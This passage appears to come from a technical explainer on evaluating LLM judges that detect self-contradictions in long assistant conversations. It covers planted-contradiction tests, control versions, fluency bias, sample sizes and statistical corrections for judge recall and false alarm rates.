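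Dialogue acts alone helped on two of these datasets and hurt on the third. The combined method did better on all three, but it gets another attempt whenever the two orders disagree, while the plain judge gets no credit. Ramnath and colleagues also tried adding an ordinary judge as a third stage. On the Anthropic data, the two extra stages turned 4.3% of all pairs from ties into correct answers and 6.6% into wrong ones, which is less accurate than chance. On WildFeedback they helped, turning 7.2% into correct answers and 3.4% into wrong ones.

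None of this measures how well a judge detects contradictions, because the datasets record which reply people preferred and the maxims don't include consistency with earlier turns. Dialogue acts might still be useful alongside a record of claims. SKG-Eval identifies an authorised revision by words such as "switch", so it could miss one phrased as "the hall has a bigger room, so let's do a buffet". A judge that labels what each message does could recognise that as a new request.

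### The missing comparison

The record makes a finding easy to check and helps weaker models find earlier commitments. But it omits context, and no later comparison can use anything the extractor leaves out. These results favour using the record as an index that points the judge to turn 2. The judge would then read turns 2 and 12 in the original conversation before deciding.

None of these studies compares a claim record with a current reasoning model that reads the whole conversation and lists the contradictions before giving a score. Shil and Samui's GPT-4o judge couldn't reason before answering. Lewis and colleagues came closest, but they ran GPT-5 at default or low reasoning settings, and at those settings the plain judge already matched the claim-checking version. SKG-Eval's lead over GPT-4o therefore doesn't show that a developer with a current model would gain anything by building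 the graph.

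## How can a judge be tested before it is trusted?

Developers can use their own transcripts to test whether a plain judge is good enough or whether a claim record would help. The basic test is to plant one contradiction in each of a set of real sessions and count how many the judge catches. A few extra versions of each session then help show why it missed the rest.

### Planting a contradiction

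In *I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020), Nie, Williamson and colleagues asked people to extend real dialogues so that the last line contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. Three more people had to agree on each contradiction in the test set. A model that read the whole dialogue told the contradictory dialogues from ordinary ones with 97% accuracy. But when the researchers deleted the earlier conflicting lines, so that the last line no longer contradicted anything, the model still flagged about two thirds of the dialogues, apparently because it had learned what a contradictory last line tends to sound like.

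A test therefore needs several versions of each session. For the dinner plan, they would be:

| Version | Correct verdict | Likely reason for a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 12 recommends a buffet, against turn 2 | Flag | The judge missed the conflict |
| Untouched copy, with a seated meal in turn 12 | Pass | False alarm |
| Buffet in turn 12, after the user asks for one in turn 7 | Pass | The judge ignored an authorised revision |
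| Buffet in turn 12, with the remark about the narrow room deleted | Pass | The judge reacted to the wording of turn 12 |

Someone should read any untouched copy that the judge flags, because real transcripts can contain contradictions that nobody planted. The judge should also see one version at a time. As Tang and colleagues point out, a pairwise judge could find a planted error just by looking for the difference between two copies.

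Another useful control is a mistake that the assistant openly corrects. *Jarvis* (2026), a project on speech agents, includes four of these in a 220-turn conversation, along with four wrong claims that stay uncorrected. A program keeps a ledger of the planted errors and rejects any generated turn that breaks the plan.

Simple edits, such as changing £1,200 to £1,400, are easy to check because a program can compare the new text with the old. Contradictions written by a language model are more varied, but errors in them can go unnoticed. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a test in which a wrong setting had cut the false Turkish answers to about two words, and some were exact copies of the correct answer. The judge chose the correct answer over the false one 96% of the time in English but only 64% in Turkish, and the gap remained when the sample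 grew from 50 to 500 items. With the setting fixed, the judge scored 100%.

Ballı found the fault only by reading the items, and recommends reading 15 to 20 of each kind before computing anything. If a share p of the items is faulty, the number needed for a probability C of seeing at least one is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty item, a developer needs to check 13 randomly chosen items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. A contradiction test probably needs every item checked. Reviewers for Panda rejected 36 of 74 contradictory drafts written by GPT-4o, mostly because the cited messages didn't clearly state what the draft was supposed to contradict. At that rate, a developer would need about 120 candidates to get 62 usable items.

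### Separating the causes

The developer can locate the failure by testing the judge on each planted conflict in three ways. Suppose it recognises 56 of 62 conflicts when shown only the two conflicting turns, finds 30 in the full sessions when asked directly about contradictions, and lowers the score for only 12 under the ordinary grading prompt. If the 12 are among the 30, and the 30 among the 56, the judge can't recognise 6 of the conflicts and misses another 26 in the full sessions. It finds another 18 when asked, but doesn't lower the score for them under the ordinary prompt. A better grading prompt might recover those 18, while a claim record or a stronger model would be more likely to help with the 26.

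In Panda's test, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all caught every contradiction when they saw only the relevant messages, so recognising the conflicts wasn't the difficulty. But having so little context also made Claude raise more false alarms, so the developer should show the controls in the same forms.

The judge should also have to name the conflicting turns. With the full transcript, GPT-4o flagged nearly all of Panda's contradictory drafts, but it also cited a contradicted message among its first three references in only 66% of cases. Some of the other correct flags may have been lucky guesses.

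### Distance and length

The developer can change the distance between the two conflicting statements without changing the conversation's length by moving the earlier statement, together with the user's message that prompted it. Adding turns before the earlier statement makes the conversation longer but keeps the distance the same. The table shows where the two statements would go.

| Session length | Distance 2 | Distance 10 | Distance 30 |
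|---|---|---|---|
| 12 turns | Turns 10 and 12 | Turns 2 and 12 | Not possible |
| 40 turns | Turns 38 and 40 | Turns 30 and 40 | Turns 10 and 40 |

A drop in recall along a row is probably caused by distance, and a drop down a column by length. Moving the earlier statement also changes how close it is to the start of the session, so some copies should place the contradiction before the last turn.

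The added turns must not create new conflicts. To avoid this in lists of medical claims, *No More Free Lunch* (2026) takes the filler from abstracts unrelated to the contradictory pairs. In a conversation, turns about parking or the thank-you note would work, as long as nothing later depends on them.

Panda's results give a rough idea of what such a test might find. MindTwin's memory system caught 48% of contradictions in shorter conversations and 31% in those of more than 620 messages, while Claude with the full transcript caught 92% and 100%. The longer group had only 13 contradictions, and Panda didn't vary distance separately.

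### Fluency against consistency

To measure fluency bias, the developer needs four versions of the same reply, one for each combination of fluent or clumsy wording and consistent or contradictory content. The table shows invented average scores out of 10 from two judges.

| Reply | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent, consistent | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Fluent, contradictory | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Clumsy, consistent | 6.8 | 7.3 |
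| Clumsy, contradictory | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Judge A takes off 2.2 points for clumsy writing when the reply is consistent and 2.0 when it is contradictory, an average of 2.1. It takes off 0.6 points for a contradiction in fluent text and 0.4 in clumsy text, an average of 0.5. So it penalizes clumsy writing about four times as much as a contradiction.

Judge B has the same averages as Judge A, 2.1 and 0.5, but it takes off 0.9 points for a contradiction in clumsy text and only 0.1 in fluent text. Judge A just gives contradictions little weight, whereas Judge B's scores suggest that it misses or discounts them when the text is fluent.

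The size of these effects depends on how clumsy the clumsy version is and how serious the contradiction is, so people should score the same four versions for comparison. The developer should also look at individual scores. An average deduction of 0.5 points could mean that the judge takes off half a point every time, or that it takes off 5 points in one session out of ten and misses the contradiction in the others.

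A developer could produce the clumsy versions with the method in *Lost in Translation* (2026), which writes the same request to a model at several levels of fluency by varying things like spelling, word choice and how well the sentences connect. To check that only the fluency has changed, the developer could adapt the prompt in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which tells a judge to compare fluency and ignore factual accuracy.

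All four versions should be about the same length, because length can change which style a judge prefers. In Ballı's data, DeepSeek chose an answer with a bullet point over the same answer without one 24% to 43% of the time when the answer was one or two words long, but 81% of the time when it was 16 words or longer.

### Sample size

To estimate a recall of about r to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the test needs roughly

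n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / d²

planted errors. For a recall near 20% and a margin of 10 points, that is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62 for each condition. If recall is near 50%, it is about 96. These should be 62 different contradictions, since 62 rewordings of the buffet would mostly test one conflict.

Comparisons between conditions are less precise. If a test uses a separate set of 62 contradictions at each of two distances, the difference in recall has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Using the same 62 contradictions at both distances usually narrows that margin and rules out a difference caused by one set being harder.

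Measuring the false alarm rate takes more sessions because false alarms are rarer. At a rate of 2%, 62 untouched copies would produce only one or two false alarms. Estimating the rate to within 1 percentage point takes about 750 copies.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the results. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends rephrasing the instructions while keeping the responses fixed, because repeating one prompt shows only the random variation between runs. It adds that three phrasings are too few for a precise estimate.

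A developer needs to measure both a judge's recall and its false alarm rate, because a judge can catch almost every error by flagging nearly everything, as Llama 3.1 8B did in the test by Lewis and colleagues. Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Nie and colleagues' best model was 85% accurate on chatbot conversations when half of them ended in a contradiction. When it checked every chatbot reply in the raw conversations, it caught 74% of the contradictions, but only 24% of its flags were correct.

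### Planted and natural errors

Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted contradictions in conference papers, and their best review system caught more than 70% of those that affected a paper's main claims. On real errors in withdrawn papers, it caught only 16% to 26%, depending on how closely its comment had to match the stated reason for withdrawal. The system was built for machine learning papers, while the withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical maths and physics, so the difference in field explains some of the gap. But in a sample of 50 planted contradictions, human raters found that 34% didn't fit well with the sentences around them, which could make them easier to spot.

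Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence in conversations. In *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, they trained a detector on contradictions written by people. It was 95% accurate on other human-written contradictions, but only 54% to 66% accurate on contradictions produced by chatbots, where guessing would score 50%. The chatbots' contradictions were often ambiguous. One chatbot said that an interview must have gone well because "they called me back to set up an interview", which is a contradiction only if both mentions refer to the same interview. The chatbots were mostly older models, so current assistants may contradict themselves in other ways.

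Planted errors can also be harder to detect than natural ones, as when Tang and colleagues asked for subtle contradictions. Even planted errors that look realistic can differ from natural ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 84% of AI-written faulty programs for students' work, yet the AI's bugs were cleaner and less varied than real ones. A developer can reduce the mismatch by collecting some natural contradictions and modelling the planted ones on them.

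### Correcting a measured error rate

Once the developer knows a judge's recall r and false alarm rate f, they can estimate how many sessions are really faulty. If the true rate is θ, the judge flags a share

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

of all sessions. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. Suppose a judge has a recall of 0.20 and a false alarm rate of 0.02, and it flags 5% of sessions. The true rate of faulty sessions is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.20 − 0.02), or about 17%. Out of 1,000 sessions, then, 167 are faulty and 833 are sound. The judge flags 33 of the faulty sessions and 17 of the sound ones, for a total of 50.

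The estimate becomes unstable when recall is close to the false alarm rate, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. The table holds the flag rate at 5% and the false alarm rate at 2%, and varies only the recall.

| Recall | Implied true rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 30% | 11% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 5% | 100% |
| 4% | 150% |

62 planted errors are enough to show that a judge is weak, but not to correct its results with much precision. If recall is 20%, give or take 10 points, the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 38%, even if the false alarm rate is known exactly. If natural errors are harder to catch than planted ones, the corrected rate will also be too low.

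The correction works much better with a good judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two review comments made a similar point, with 87% recall and a 3% false alarm rate. To get a margin of error, the researchers recomputed the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and varying the recall and false alarm rate within their uncertainty.

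A team that changes its assistant should measure the judge again. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing the old rates assumes the judge behaves the same way with every model. If a new assistant's contradictions were subtler and recall fell from 20% to 10%, the share of flagged sessions would drop from 5% to 3.3% even if the conversations had not improved.

### Error rates known only within bounds

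Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose a method for developers who have few human labels. It uses a small set of items that both people and the judge have labelled, and a much larger set that only the judge has labelled. The method, constrained maximum likelihood, looks for the values of θ, r and f that make all these labels most probable, which means maximising

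a log(θr) + b log(θ(1 − r)) + c log((1 − θ)f) + d log((1 − θ)(1 − f)) + g log p + h log(1 − p)

In the small set, a and b are the numbers of faulty items that the judge flagged and passed, and c and d are the same counts for sound items. In the large set, g and h are the numbers of items flagged and passed, and p is the expected share of items flagged, from the formula above.

The new part is that r and f must stay within set ranges. By default, the method uses the small set to calculate a range that contains each rate with 75% probability. For example, if the judge caught 2 of 10 faulty items, its recall would have to be between about 12% and 40%. This prevents the method from settling on an implausible recall because of a few unusual labels.

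In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, the method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated rate by up to about 9%. A version that groups items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% when labels were scarce. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of human labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to adding about 10% more labels, so the basic method helps only modestly. Neither test involved long conversations.

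Wrong bounds on a judge's recall or false alarm rate bias the estimated failure rate, and more data won't remove that bias. The bounds on false alarms matter most when failures are rare. At a true failure rate of 5%, a small mistake in the assumed false alarm rate biases the estimate 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the assumed recall. A developer could take the bounds from a test with planted errors, but if those are easier to catch than real ones, the judge's recall on real errors may fall outside the bounds.

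### Sessions that the judge passed

People still need to confirm the planted contradictions, settle ambiguous cases and read some of the sessions that the judge passed. In the example of 1,000 sessions, the judge passes 950, and 133 of those (14%) contain an error it missed. By Ballı's formula, reading 31 of the 950 passed sessions at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one with a missed error.

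A larger sample also gives an estimate that doesn't depend on planted errors. Suppose people read all 50 flagged sessions and confirm 33, then read 100 random passed sessions and find errors in 14. The estimated number of faulty sessions is 33 + 0.14 × 950 = 166, almost the same as the corrected figure. The 95% range for the true share of faulty sessions is about 11% to 24%, narrower than the 11% to 38% from 62 planted errors. The judge's estimated recall on natural errors is 33 out of 166, or 20%, with a range of about 14% to 29%. Reading real sessions is therefore better for measuring how often the judge fails, though the planted test is more useful for finding out why it fails.

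The sample must be random, or the developer must correct for how they chose it. They might want to include a larger share of long sessions, because those are more likely to contain late contradictions. If sessions over 30 turns make up 10% of the traffic but half of the sample, the developer should compute separate error rates for long and short sessions, then weight them 10% and 90%. Two people should read at least some of the sessions independently, since the annotators in the study by Zhang and colleagues each missed defects that the other found.
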